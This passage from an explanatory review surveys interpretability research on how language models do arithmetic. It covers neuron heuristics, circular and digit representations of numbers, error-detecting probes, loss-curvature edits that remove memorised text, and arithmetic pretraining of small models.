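| Possible answer | 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 130 to 160 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 148 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
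| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |

No single rule gives the answer, but 158 gets the most support in total. The third neuron is only an illustration, and real neurons add support of varying strength. Some also affect the answer indirectly. For example, one responds when the second number leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 after division by 50, as 68 does. Neurons like this often pass information to later layers without favouring particular answers.

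The method may fail when a neuron that should vote stays inactive. For example, 157 and 158 tie if the neuron for answers ending in 8 is inactive. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had slightly more suitable heuristics on average, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

Disabling neurons gives better evidence that the heuristics matter. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one pattern, average accuracy was 56% on addition problems that fit the pattern and 86% on those that did not. Much of the neurons' effect is therefore on problems that fit their pattern, as expected if the model uses these heuristics to add.

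Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. A memorised sum covers one calculation, but a heuristic for answers between 150 and 180 covers more than 4,000 subtractions with numbers up to 300. A heuristic does not give an exact result, whereas a calculation procedure does. The researchers also call the heuristics "memorized rules", so whether this counts as memorisation depends on whether the term includes rules as well as answers.

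The 91% figure probably overstates how closely the neurons follow the patterns. The researchers chose the patterns by eye, and they counted a neuron as a match if at least 60% of the sums that activated it most strongly fitted the pattern. The evidence on how a small model adds accurately also comes mainly from Llama 3 8B, which got 97% of the additions right. The other two small models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, got 30% and 23%.

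The same neurons also seem to handle sums in different formats. Naganna and colleagues located the important neurons in three Llama models separately for bare sums, word problems and Python code, and found a shared core. In Llama 3 8B, they took sums that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. The model therefore does not need a separate circuit for word problems. But the copied activations came from a run in which the model had already worked out the answer, so the experiment does not show why those neurons went wrong in the failed run. They may have received poor information from earlier layers.

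### Numbers as positions on circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that the three models they studied represent a number as a position on several circles at once. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 share a position, and on a circle of period 100, so do 3 and 103. Numbers also lie along a straight line, with larger numbers further out. Together, the line and the circles form a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

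Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. On a circle of period T, the number n lies at an angle of 360° × n/T. For 27 + 46:

| Circle | Angle of 27 | Angle of 46 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 252° | 216° | 468°, the same as 108° | 3 |
| Period 100 | 97.2° | 165.6° | 262.8° | 73 |

The circle of period 100 gives the whole answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 7° would turn 73 into 75. On the circle of period 10 they are 36° apart, so the same error would leave the last digit at 3. The nearest number to 75 that ends in 3 is 73, so the two circles together still give the right answer.

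A network cannot simply add two angles, because it stores a position on a circle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. It has to combine the coordinates of both numbers, as in the rule

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

In the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, the MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix fitted the final token's hidden state better than a general 27-dimensional statistical summary. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix for the sum in all three models and take this as compelling evidence that all three add by rotation. The finding alone doesn't establish this, because a model could compute the sum another way and still store the result on a helix.

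### A separate code for each digit

Levy and Geva (2025) report in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, are more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. In 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10. If a model stored each number as a single quantity and calculated with some noise, small errors would be the most common.

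The same model correctly answers about half of all sums of seven two-digit numbers, and there are around 100 trillion such sums, far too many to memorise.

Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit of a number from its own circle. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for reading the whole value from one circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. With numbers written in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%, except in base 5. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama receives 512 as one token, while Mistral receives it as three.

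To test whether Llama uses these circles, the researchers gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated the circle for one digit by half a turn. For the tens digit, this should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, though about half of its answers were close. When the researchers instead tried to change the number as a single quantity, they succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The digit circles have some influence on the answer, but the model may also hold the number in other forms, or may already have passed it on before the researchers intervened.

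The noisy carries that Wen and colleagues describe could also explain many of the errors that prompted this work, because a carry that is wrong by one changes the answer by exactly 10 or 100. An answer of 633 instead of 833 is harder to explain this way, because the carry would have to be wrong by two.

A circle for the tens digit is also hard to distinguish from a circle of period 100. The numbers from 30 to 39 share a single point on the tens-digit circle, but spread along an arc of about 32° on the period-100 circle. If a probe turns the period-100 circle back by 16.2°, all ten numbers lie within 18° of the point for 3, which is close enough to read the digit correctly. A half-turn also has the same effect on both circles, changing a tens digit of 7 to 2 on one and moving 75 to 25 on the other. The digit account and the period account may therefore describe the same structure.

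### Sums, months and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in an ordinary sum, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Earlier work had found that models represent months, weekdays and hours on circles, so the model could instead have moved six steps round a circle of twelve.

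They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B computes the result in word problems at roughly the same point. Removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP block instead left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers. All but one of the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28.

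The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4 = 22, the period-10 neurons together point to 2 on their circle, as do the period-20 neurons on theirs. Two neurons represent whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers removed only these, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring number, such as 21 or 23 instead of 22. Small periods thus seem to separate the right answer from its neighbours, as in the example of 27 + 46.

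Feucht and colleagues also copied the internal state from questions about months into ordinary sums. The state copied from "six months after August" should make the model answer 14. Such transfers gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. One would expect these answers, such as 114, if the copied state fixed the position on the circles but not the hundreds.

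The transfers also showed where some errors come from. The model gave the wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October, where the correct sum is 30 (10 + 20). Across the month questions it got wrong, the copied state still produced the correct sum in 63% of transfers, so in those cases the model had added correctly and made its mistake when converting the sum to a month. Someone checking only the final answers would have attributed these errors to bad arithmetic.

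The researchers studied only one model, and its answer may depend on more than the circles. To steer the model to a different sum by moving its state along the circles, they had to make the change ten times as strong as normal.

### Circles that do not drive the answer

Circular patterns are very common. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the embeddings of numbers, the lists of values that a model assigns to each token before any processing. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in every language model they examined, including models with quite different designs, and in simple word embeddings that predate large language models. The same periods appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

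A count of numbers can show a pattern of period 10 even though it cannot add, so the pattern alone is not evidence that a model calculates with it. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether a simple probe could identify a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer. For an LSTM, an older type of network, it scored no better than chance, although the LSTM had the stronger pattern. This is possible because the average embeddings of numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4 can differ clearly even when individual embeddings vary so much that the two groups overlap.

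Swapping numbers between passages of the training text, so that they no longer matched the surrounding words, lowered the transformer's score from 85 to 29. Replacing each number with a random one, drawn according to how often it occurs in the text, lowered the score to chance. The pattern of periods stayed nearly the same in both cases. Usable information about last digits therefore seems to come from the contexts in which numbers appear, while the periods come from the numbers' frequencies alone.

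Even usable circles may contribute little to the answer. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for a small set of directions in the hidden state that controls the answer, meaning that copying the values along them from one sum to another also transfers the result. Copying only the 11 directions closest to the circles produced 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B, a newer and somewhat larger model. The remaining directions in Gemma produced only 7% on their own, so the full effect required both groups. When the researchers steered the models directly along the circles, the intended number became the top answer in 52% of cases for Llama and about 5% for Gemma, which is close to chance.

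Most of the detailed evidence for the circular account comes from Llama and models of its generation, so the result for Gemma is a reason not to assume that every small model adds this way. Gemma also receives numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama receives up to three digits together, but the study does not test whether this explains the different results.

Juan and colleagues also found that Gemma works out both digits of a two-digit answer before it writes the first. For example, when the answer was 52, they replaced part of the hidden state just before the first digit with the matching part from a sum whose answer is 57. They chose a part that has almost no influence on the next digit, and Gemma still wrote 5. But in 77.6% of such cases, its top choice for the second digit was the one from the other sum, here 7. This is compatible with the idea that models look only one column ahead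 when they carry, since a two-digit answer has only one column to the right of the first digit.

### What the activations contain when the answer is wrong

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B 319,972 sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model got 3,329 of them wrong (1.04%). For each digit position, the table shows how many of the wrong answers had an error there.

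| Digit | Wrong answers affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3,328 | almost 100% |
| Tens | 2,203 | 66% |
| Units | 537 | 16% |

The model writes the hundreds digit first, so the concentration of errors there fits the accounts of carrying from left to right better than it fits gaps in a table of memorised sums. However, a wrong carry does not fully explain the errors, because about two thirds of the wrong answers also had a wrong tens digit. Perhaps a wrong first digit sometimes causes errors in the digits that follow.

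Sun and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer. They used 800 sums, half of which the model had got wrong, and kept 30% of them for testing. In the last layers, one set of probes predicted the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct one, both with over 90% accuracy. The model's own digit was correct in only half of the sums, so a probe that just read the model's output would have scored about 50% on the second task. To reach 90%, the second set of probes must have found the correct digit in at least about 80% of the sums the model got wrong.

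The researchers offer evidence against the possibility that the probes read the two numbers from the hidden state and learned to add them. Probes could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy at layer 5, but could not predict the answer well until much later layers. The researchers do not claim that the model has a clean copy of the right answer. They think the probes more likely improve on partial, noisy information about the result.

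Wen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation based on Qwen3-4B. In its last layer, the hidden states cluster by the digit the model is about to write, and each cluster divides into smaller groups according to the carry. Correct answers mostly lie well inside these groups, while wrong ones tend to lie in the gaps between them. A state halfway between 3 and 4 contains evidence for both digits, so one probe can learn to read the model's choice from it and another the correct digit. On this view, a model that writes 3 instead of 4 has rounded a borderline estimate the wrong way, rather than failed to output a correct answer it had already computed.

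When Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the model's first digit would be right, most were over 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%. Results were similar for Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion parameters. The same probes also worked on word problems. The researchers took GSM8K problems that need only addition, replaced their numbers with random three-digit ones, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. Without further training, the probes correctly classified about 85% of the steps as right or wrong. This agrees with the finding by Naganna and colleagues that models use the same neurons for bare sums and word problems. When Gemma used ordinary written reasoning instead of fixed equations, the best probe was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

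Detecting an error was much easier than getting the model to correct it. When a detector correctly flagged a wrong step, the researchers told the model that the step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step. The model corrected at most 11.8% of these errors.

### How the accounts fit together

The accounts mostly describe different levels of the same process. Circles and digit codes are ways a model represents numbers, while heuristics are rules that individual neurons apply to them. The 28 neurons in Llama fit both accounts. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 8 follows one of the heuristics on Nikankin and colleagues' list, and it also responds with period 10, like the neurons that add on a circle. Together, many such approximate rules could carry out something close to a rotation.

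Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of a more complex mechanism, since many neurons respond to ranges or to particular digits, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark see a single method. For Gemma 4 12B, at least, the results favour Nikankin and colleagues' view. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

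The accounts also predict different results for numbers larger than a model has learned to handle. Heuristics based on ranges should fail first, because a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with an answer of 15,700. Rules about the last digit might still work, in which case the model would get the last digit right but the size of the number wrong.

In principle, rotation works for numbers of any size, but a circle of period 100 cannot distinguish 22 from 122 or 5,022. A model without longer periods, or some other accurate measure of size, would be unable to determine the leading digits. The answers of 114 instead of 14 in Feucht and colleagues' experiment look like a small-scale example of this problem.

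Encoding numbers digit by digit should work for longer sums than other encodings, because each extra digit only repeats the same small calculation. The hard parts are aligning the digits and carrying between them, and models tend to make mistakes there on long sums.

None of these studies tests the predictions properly. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, Feucht and colleagues up to 100, and Juan and colleagues up to 99. Sun and colleagues trained new probes on sums of numbers with up to five digits, and these worked about as well as the earlier probes, but this result does not show how the model calculates.

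A long sum may not involve unfamiliar numbers for a model like Llama 3 8B, because its tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits. Fu and colleagues point out that when these groups line up, each group in the answer is the sum of two groups and perhaps a carry, with anything above 999 carried to the next group. The model could therefore use the same heuristics or circles as for short sums, but it would also need a reliable way to carry between groups. Experiments on sums that fit into single tokens cannot show whether it has one.

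## Removing the weights used for memorised text

Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI research company, removed weights that a model uses to recite its training text. This damaged the model's arithmetic but largely spared its logical reasoning. That result alone does not show that the model had memorised the answers to arithmetic problems.

### Loss curvature

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and training adjusts the weights to lower this loss. After training, researchers can move the model in one direction by changing many weights slightly, in fixed proportions, and measure how the loss changes. The loss has high curvature in that direction if it rises steeply, and is flat if it barely changes.

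For a single memorised passage, the loss has high curvature in some directions, because even a small change to the relevant weights spoils exact recall. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy used the curvature around each training example to measure how strongly a network had memorised it, in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*.

Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over a large amount of text, which reverses the relationship. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one memorised passage in a sample of a million, and none for the others. Its average curvature is 0.001. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of only 1 for every passage, which gives an average of 1. The direction for the memorised passage is therefore almost flat on average, despite being very sharp for that passage. Any other direction that matters for only a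 few texts will also be almost flat on average, whatever it is used for.

### How the edit works

The main experiment used OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and public training data. Merullo and colleagues edited two of the weight matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25. For each matrix W, the procedure was:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Record the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output, which measure how sensitive the loss is to small changes there.
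2. Average these records into two covariance matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. A describes which input patterns are common and strong, and G describes which output patterns affect the loss most.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, which are their separate underlying patterns. Each output pattern uᵢ has an eigenvalue λᵢ, and each input pattern vⱼ has an eigenvalue μⱼ, which give their strengths.
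4. Treat each pair of patterns as one direction in the weights, with a "curvature mass" of λᵢ·μⱼ. The amount of W that lies along this direction is Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Keep the pairs with the most curvature mass until they hold 60% of the total. Set Cᵢⱼ to zero for all the others and rebuild the matrix.

The product λᵢ·μⱼ is the K-FAC approximation of the curvature. Computing the curvature exactly would require a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which would be far too large for a language model.

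Here is a small example with three output patterns and three input patterns:

| | μ₁ = 5 | μ₂ = 3 | μ₃ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = 6 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| λ₂ = 3 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| λ₃ = 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The entries total 100. The three largest (30, 18 and 15) add up to 63, which is enough to meet the 60% target, so the edit keeps those three pairs and deletes the other six. Keeping 60% of the curvature can therefore mean deleting most of the directions.

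The edit does not need a list of passages to forget, although the researchers used memorised passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold. They also tested the idea on an image classifier, where it is easier to tell what a network has memorised. They gave 10% of its training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. A similar edit reduced its recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and increased the share of the same images it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. This is good evidence that flat directions hold memorised items, but they may also hold other things.

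### What the model lost

Before the edit, OLMo-2 7B could recite almost all of the test passages. Afterwards it could recite 3.4% of the passages from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations that had not been used to choose the settings. It also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (lower is better) rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
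|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The mathematics tests included GSM8K, where the score fell from 67.5% to 44.7%, and a set of two-digit additions and subtractions. The range in the table implies that the model lost between a quarter and a third of its correct answers to the two-digit problems. These came with five worked examples and were not word problems, so the model did not have to choose a method. The edit must therefore have damaged its ability to calculate or to write the result.

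Some tests from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, show the contrast more clearly:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Navigation instructions | 70.8% | 62.4% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |

Each test has about 250 questions, so the gains of less than 5 points may be due to chance, but the drops in counting and arithmetic are much too large for that. On multistep arithmetic, the model kept only 40% of its original score, well below the range that Merullo and colleagues report for mathematics.

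On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science stayed at about 26%. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The edited model therefore lost more than half of its advantage over guessing in mathematics. The next largest falls were in business, health and chemistry, which probably involve more calculation or factual recall than computer science does.

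The model's recall of rarer facts fell more than its recall of common ones. It still knew most countries' largest cities, but its score for naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The ranking of facts by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model and a measure that only roughly follows frequency.

### The sheep problem

Merullo and colleagues illustrate the damage to arithmetic with a GSM8K problem about the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, then added 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. The edited model wrote the same steps but gave the last sum as 220.

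A calculator would correct this calculation error, but the error is not clearly due to a missing number fact. The model still got both multiplications right, and it is unlikely to have stored 20 + 80 + 160 as a single sum. The failed step was the only one that required two operations at once, which is difficult for small models even without an edit.

In a second pair of solutions, the edited model's logic seems better, but it reached the right answer partly by luck. The problem is to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is False. The original model answered True and the edited model answered False. The edited model wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as True, and got the right answer only because it then combined this result with False using "and", where the original model had used "or". Single examples like these are therefore weak evidence about what the edit changed.

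Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that not all of the edited model's solutions are so close to the originals. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a web article about the research, makes a stronger claim, suggesting that the lower mathematics scores come largely from arithmetic errors. This is plausible given the results on plain sums, but neither publication reports how many of the new GSM8K errors are in calculation and how many in method.

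### What a calculator test would show

Neither the paper nor the article reports a test of the edited model with a calculator. Such a test would show how much of the fall on GSM8K comes from arithmetic. In the earlier formula, accuracy ≈ s · pᵏ, damage to the choice of method (s) and damage to calculation (p) could produce the same scores. With four calculations per problem (k = 4):

| | s | p | Score without a calculator | Score with a perfect calculator |
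|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.99 | 67% | 70% |
| Edit damages only calculation | 0.70 | 0.89 | 44% | 70% |
| Edit damages only the choice of method | 0.465 | 0.99 | 45% | 47% |

The values of s and p are invented to match the reported scores. With these values, a fairly small loss of accuracy in each calculation, from 99% to 89%, would be enough to explain the whole fall. If a calculator brought the edited model back to about 70%, the edit would have left the model's choice of method intact. If the score stayed near 47%, the edit would have damaged that choice too.

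For a fair comparison, the original model would need the same calculator, and the test would have to check for copying errors. A complete recovery would confirm that the missing ability was calculation, but not that the model had memorised its arithmetic, since a calculator replaces stored sums and a general procedure equally well.

### Is the arithmetic memorised?

Merullo and colleagues accept that the deleted directions could hold "precise and sophisticated structure", such as the circular representations of numbers, or narrower patterns like the heuristics, and they do not conclude that arithmetic is memorised. Goodfire likewise says the model uses a "learnt rule" for 30 + 60 that shares parts of the model with memorised text.

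This caution is needed because curvature is averaged over all the text used to measure it. If sums make up only a small part of that text, the weights for even a perfect addition procedure will look flat, just like the weights for one memorised poem, because most passages don't use them. A simple check would be to measure the curvature again on text full of varied sums. Weights for a general procedure should then move towards the top of the ranking, because many sums would use them, while weights for individual sums should stay near the bottom.

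Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, show that the text or images used to measure curvature affect how well memorised material can be separated from general knowledge. They trained an image classifier with 10% wrong labels, then kept only its high-curvature directions. In one late layer, this separated memorised labels from general knowledge quite well when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images, but less well when they included the wrong labels. In another classifier, which had memorised random images, the separation was clear in the first layer and absent in the last.

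Bernstein and colleagues also explain how such an edit can remove something useful. In a simplified linear model with n training examples, r useful features and d useless ones, a useful feature becomes mixed up with the useless ones if its variance is below

1 + √(d / (n − r))

The useless features have a variance of 1. With d = 100 and n − r = 400, the threshold is 1.5, so deleting the weakest directions would also damage a useful feature with a variance of 1.4. Removing weights could destroy a rarely used calculation procedure in a similar way, though a language model is far more complicated than this example.

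Merullo and colleagues' own results also show that a model can stop reciting many memorised passages and keep most of its arithmetic, which counts against a simple link between the two. They tested an older method called BalancedSubnet, which learns to suppress a given list of passages. It reduced recitation of similar passages to 6.0%, and perplexity rose slightly more than with the curvature edit. The model still scored 61.0% on GSM8K and 27.2% on multistep arithmetic. The comparison with the curvature edit is imperfect because BalancedSubnet left 60% of the historical quotations intact and so removed less memorised text overall.

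If the model stores sums as separate facts, the pattern for rare and common facts suggests that the edit should damage rare sums more than common ones of similar difficulty. Researchers could test this by counting how often each sum appears in OLMo-2's public training data. They would have to match the sums for difficulty, since common numbers are often easier to calculate with.

### Whether any damage would do the same

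Arithmetic may also get worse because its answers must be exact. A slightly damaged model can often replace one word with another and still make sense, but an answer of 220 is wrong if the correct answer is 260. If so, many kinds of damage should harm arithmetic, including damage unrelated to memorisation.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, provide some evidence for this. They removed a quarter of the layers from models in three families, without trying to target memorised text. They then gave the models problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, in which every number and every answer is a single digit. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29%, and further training raised it only to 51.1%. As in the sheep problem, one damaged model planned a word problem correctly but made an arithmetic mistake. It worked out that Gary has 4 × 8 = 32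 chickens, but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192.

But the effect on arithmetic depends on which part of the model is damaged. When Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on simple sums fell most for layers near the middle, while the model could do without some later layers on GSM8K. This suggests that part of the damage comes from removing particular components used for calculation. In Llama 3 8B, the result of a sum is available by about layer 19 of 32. If OLMo-2 7B works similarly, an edit to layers 23 to 25 may mainly damage the later steps that turn a result into a written answer.

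Other studies of damaged models give mixed results. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed groups of components from two models. GSM8K scores fell to 0% in nearly every case, but scores fell less on multiple-choice tests, where guessing keeps them above zero.

Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, does not always affect arithmetic most. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) looked at problems that models solved before quantisation but not after, and found a larger share of both method errors and execution errors, which include arithmetic mistakes. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), one form of quantisation raised the number of "overthinking" errors in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in which the model doubts or abandons sound work, from 19 to 64.

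None of these studies removed a similar amount of weight from the same three layers of OLMo-2 7B without regard to curvature, which is the control the curvature edit needs. If arithmetic fell just as far under that control while performance on logic tasks held up, arithmetic's dependence on flat directions would explain little. A much smaller fall in arithmetic would strengthen the case for specialised weights.

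### A single direction for reasoning and recall

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) seems to class arithmetic as reasoning rather than memorisation. It treats GSM8K as a reasoning test and gives (5 + 2) × 3 as an example of a question that needs reasoning. Hong, Zhou and colleagues worked with hidden states, which change with every question, whereas Merullo and colleagues edited the fixed weights.

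They studied Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo-2 7B. For each layer, they subtracted the average hidden state for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions:

r = mean(h for reasoning questions) − mean(h for memory questions)

The resulting direction r separated the two groups in all four models. To test whether r affects the answers, the researchers added a multiple of it to the hidden state, h′ = h + αr, with α chosen on separate questions. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 49.0% to 53.1%, but the other three models' scores rose by only 0.8 to 1.6 points.

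The findings of Hong and colleagues differ from those of Merullo and colleagues partly because of how the questions were labelled. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the MMLU-Pro questions from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.5 as reasoning. It was told to add 0.5 if a question contained numbers and 0.3 for each calculation the question needed. A question that needed one stored product, such as 7 × 8, would score 0.8 and count as reasoning. The study cannot show whether a model recalls its sums or works them out, because both count as reasoning.

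The effect on GSM8K is also hard to interpret. OLMo-2 7B's score rose from 11.5% to 12.3%, but Merullo and colleagues measured 67.5% for a model of the same family and size before their edit. Hong and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens, which may explain part of the difference. A gain of 0.8 points from such a low starting score is weak evidence of how the model solves problems under better conditions, and the scores do not separate method errors from calculation errors.

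Hong and colleagues argue that the direction reflects more than wording, because it works across subjects, question formats and languages. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested this more directly on Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction classified 99.75% of them correctly, but a simple classifier using only their vocabulary reached 96%. A direction that separates the two groups may therefore mostly reflect whether a question looks like mathematics.

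Nabi then compared the model with a version trained further on GSM8K. A single direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. The average cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Anyone using such a direction to study a model would have to find it again after further training.

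## Training small models on arithmetic

Researchers can train a model to improve its arithmetic and see what else changes. If training on bare sums raises its score on word problems, calculation errors were probably limiting that score, because bare sums don't show the model how to choose the right operation for a word problem. If a model trained on some sums can solve others, it has learned more than a list of answers. The evidence for broader learning is stronger when the new sums are less similar to the training sums. Solving 348 + 271 after training on 347 + 271 and 348 + 272 is weak evidence, while solving a ten-digit sum after training only on three-digit numbers is strong evidence.

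### Practice on bare sums

Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, trained two sizes of FlanT5 and three of GPT-2 on arithmetic. These models have about 120 to 780 million parameters and are old and weak by current standards. A program generated nearly 1.3 million exercises, such as 90352 − 19621, 552 × 4 and 1% of 3200, using numbers of up to seven digits. The models went through the exercises twice and then trained on GSM8K, while comparison models trained on GSM8K alone.

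One GSM8K training set contained the original 6,961 problems with human solutions. The other contained about 175,000 solutions to the same problems, all written by Mistral 7B and all reaching the right answer. The table gives GSM8K scores with and without the arithmetic practice.

| Model | 6,961 solutions | 175,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-Base | 7.7% → 10.5% | 17.5% → 21.4% |
| FlanT5-Large | 12.9% → 17.1% | 22.4% → 27.7% |
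| GPT-2 | 5.5% → 6.6% | 14.8% → 19.6% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7.9% → 7.4% | 21.4% → 25.9% |
| GPT-2 Large | 8.5% → 7.1% | 19.9% → 24.3% |

With the larger set, every model gained between 3.9 and 5.3 points. Gains were much bigger on MultiArith, a set of simpler problems, where FlanT5-Large rose from 45.0% to 73.3%. This makes sense if the model already chose the right method for most of these problems but then miscalculated.

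A higher score could come from something other than better calculation, so Gangwar and colleagues tested the calculations within the solutions. In one GSM8K problem, Dylan buys 38 chicken sausages and 6 more fish sausages than chicken, and the task is to find the total. Without the arithmetic practice, FlanT5-Large planned the solution correctly but made two calculation errors, writing 6 + 38 = 42 and then 38 + 42 = 74. With the practice, it correctly got 44 and 82.

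The in-solution test turns this problem into two questions. In the first, the model reads the problem and the start of a correct solution, "He bought 38 + 6 =", and has to write the next number. In the second, it reads the correct solution up to "38 + 44 =", so it is given the correct 44 even if it answered the first question wrongly. Because the model never has to choose which calculation to do, the test comes close to measuring p, the chance of getting a single calculation right, on the sums that GSM8K requires.

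Practice improved accuracy on this test by 11.7% on average, which is enough to explain the higher GSM8K scores. With the larger training set, those scores rose by between 21% and 32% of their original values. If a typical problem takes three calculations, the formula accuracy ≈ s · pᵏ gives gains of that size when p, the accuracy of each calculation, rises by only 7% to 10% and the choice of method stays the same.

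The test also helps to explain why two scores fell. After training on the small GSM8K set, the GPT-2 models that had practised arithmetic made fewer arithmetic errors than those that had not. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large nevertheless solved fewer problems, presumably because they had become worse at choosing the method. Gangwar and colleagues suggest that the exercises had specialised the models in arithmetic and that 6,961 examples were too few to adapt them to word problems. More than two passes through the exercises did not help further and sometimes lowered the GSM8K score.

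To test whether the models had memorised sums that appear in the GSM8K test, the researchers deleted every training exercise containing one of those calculations, except calculations with single-digit numbers, and trained two models again. Almost all of the gain remained: FlanT5-Base scored 21.2% instead of 21.4%, and the smallest GPT-2 scored 19.4% instead of 19.6%. This rules out recall of the exact sums. It is a weaker test of whether the models learned a general procedure, because the training data contained more than a million similar sums.

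Another concern is that the models with arithmetic practice also had more training in total. In a second experiment that bears on this, Gangwar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on Tülu 3, a general collection of nearly 900,000 instructions and answers, with and without the arithmetic exercises. In a third run, they replaced a tenth of the general examples with the exercises, which kept the total amount of text about the same. ASDiv, like SVAMP, is a set of mostly short word problems.

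| Training data | GSM8K | ASDiv | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| General examples | 15.0% | 24.5% | 19.9% |
| General examples and exercises | 16.3% | 36.9% | 28.1% |
| 90% of general examples, and exercises | 12.6% | 36.3% | 29.7% |

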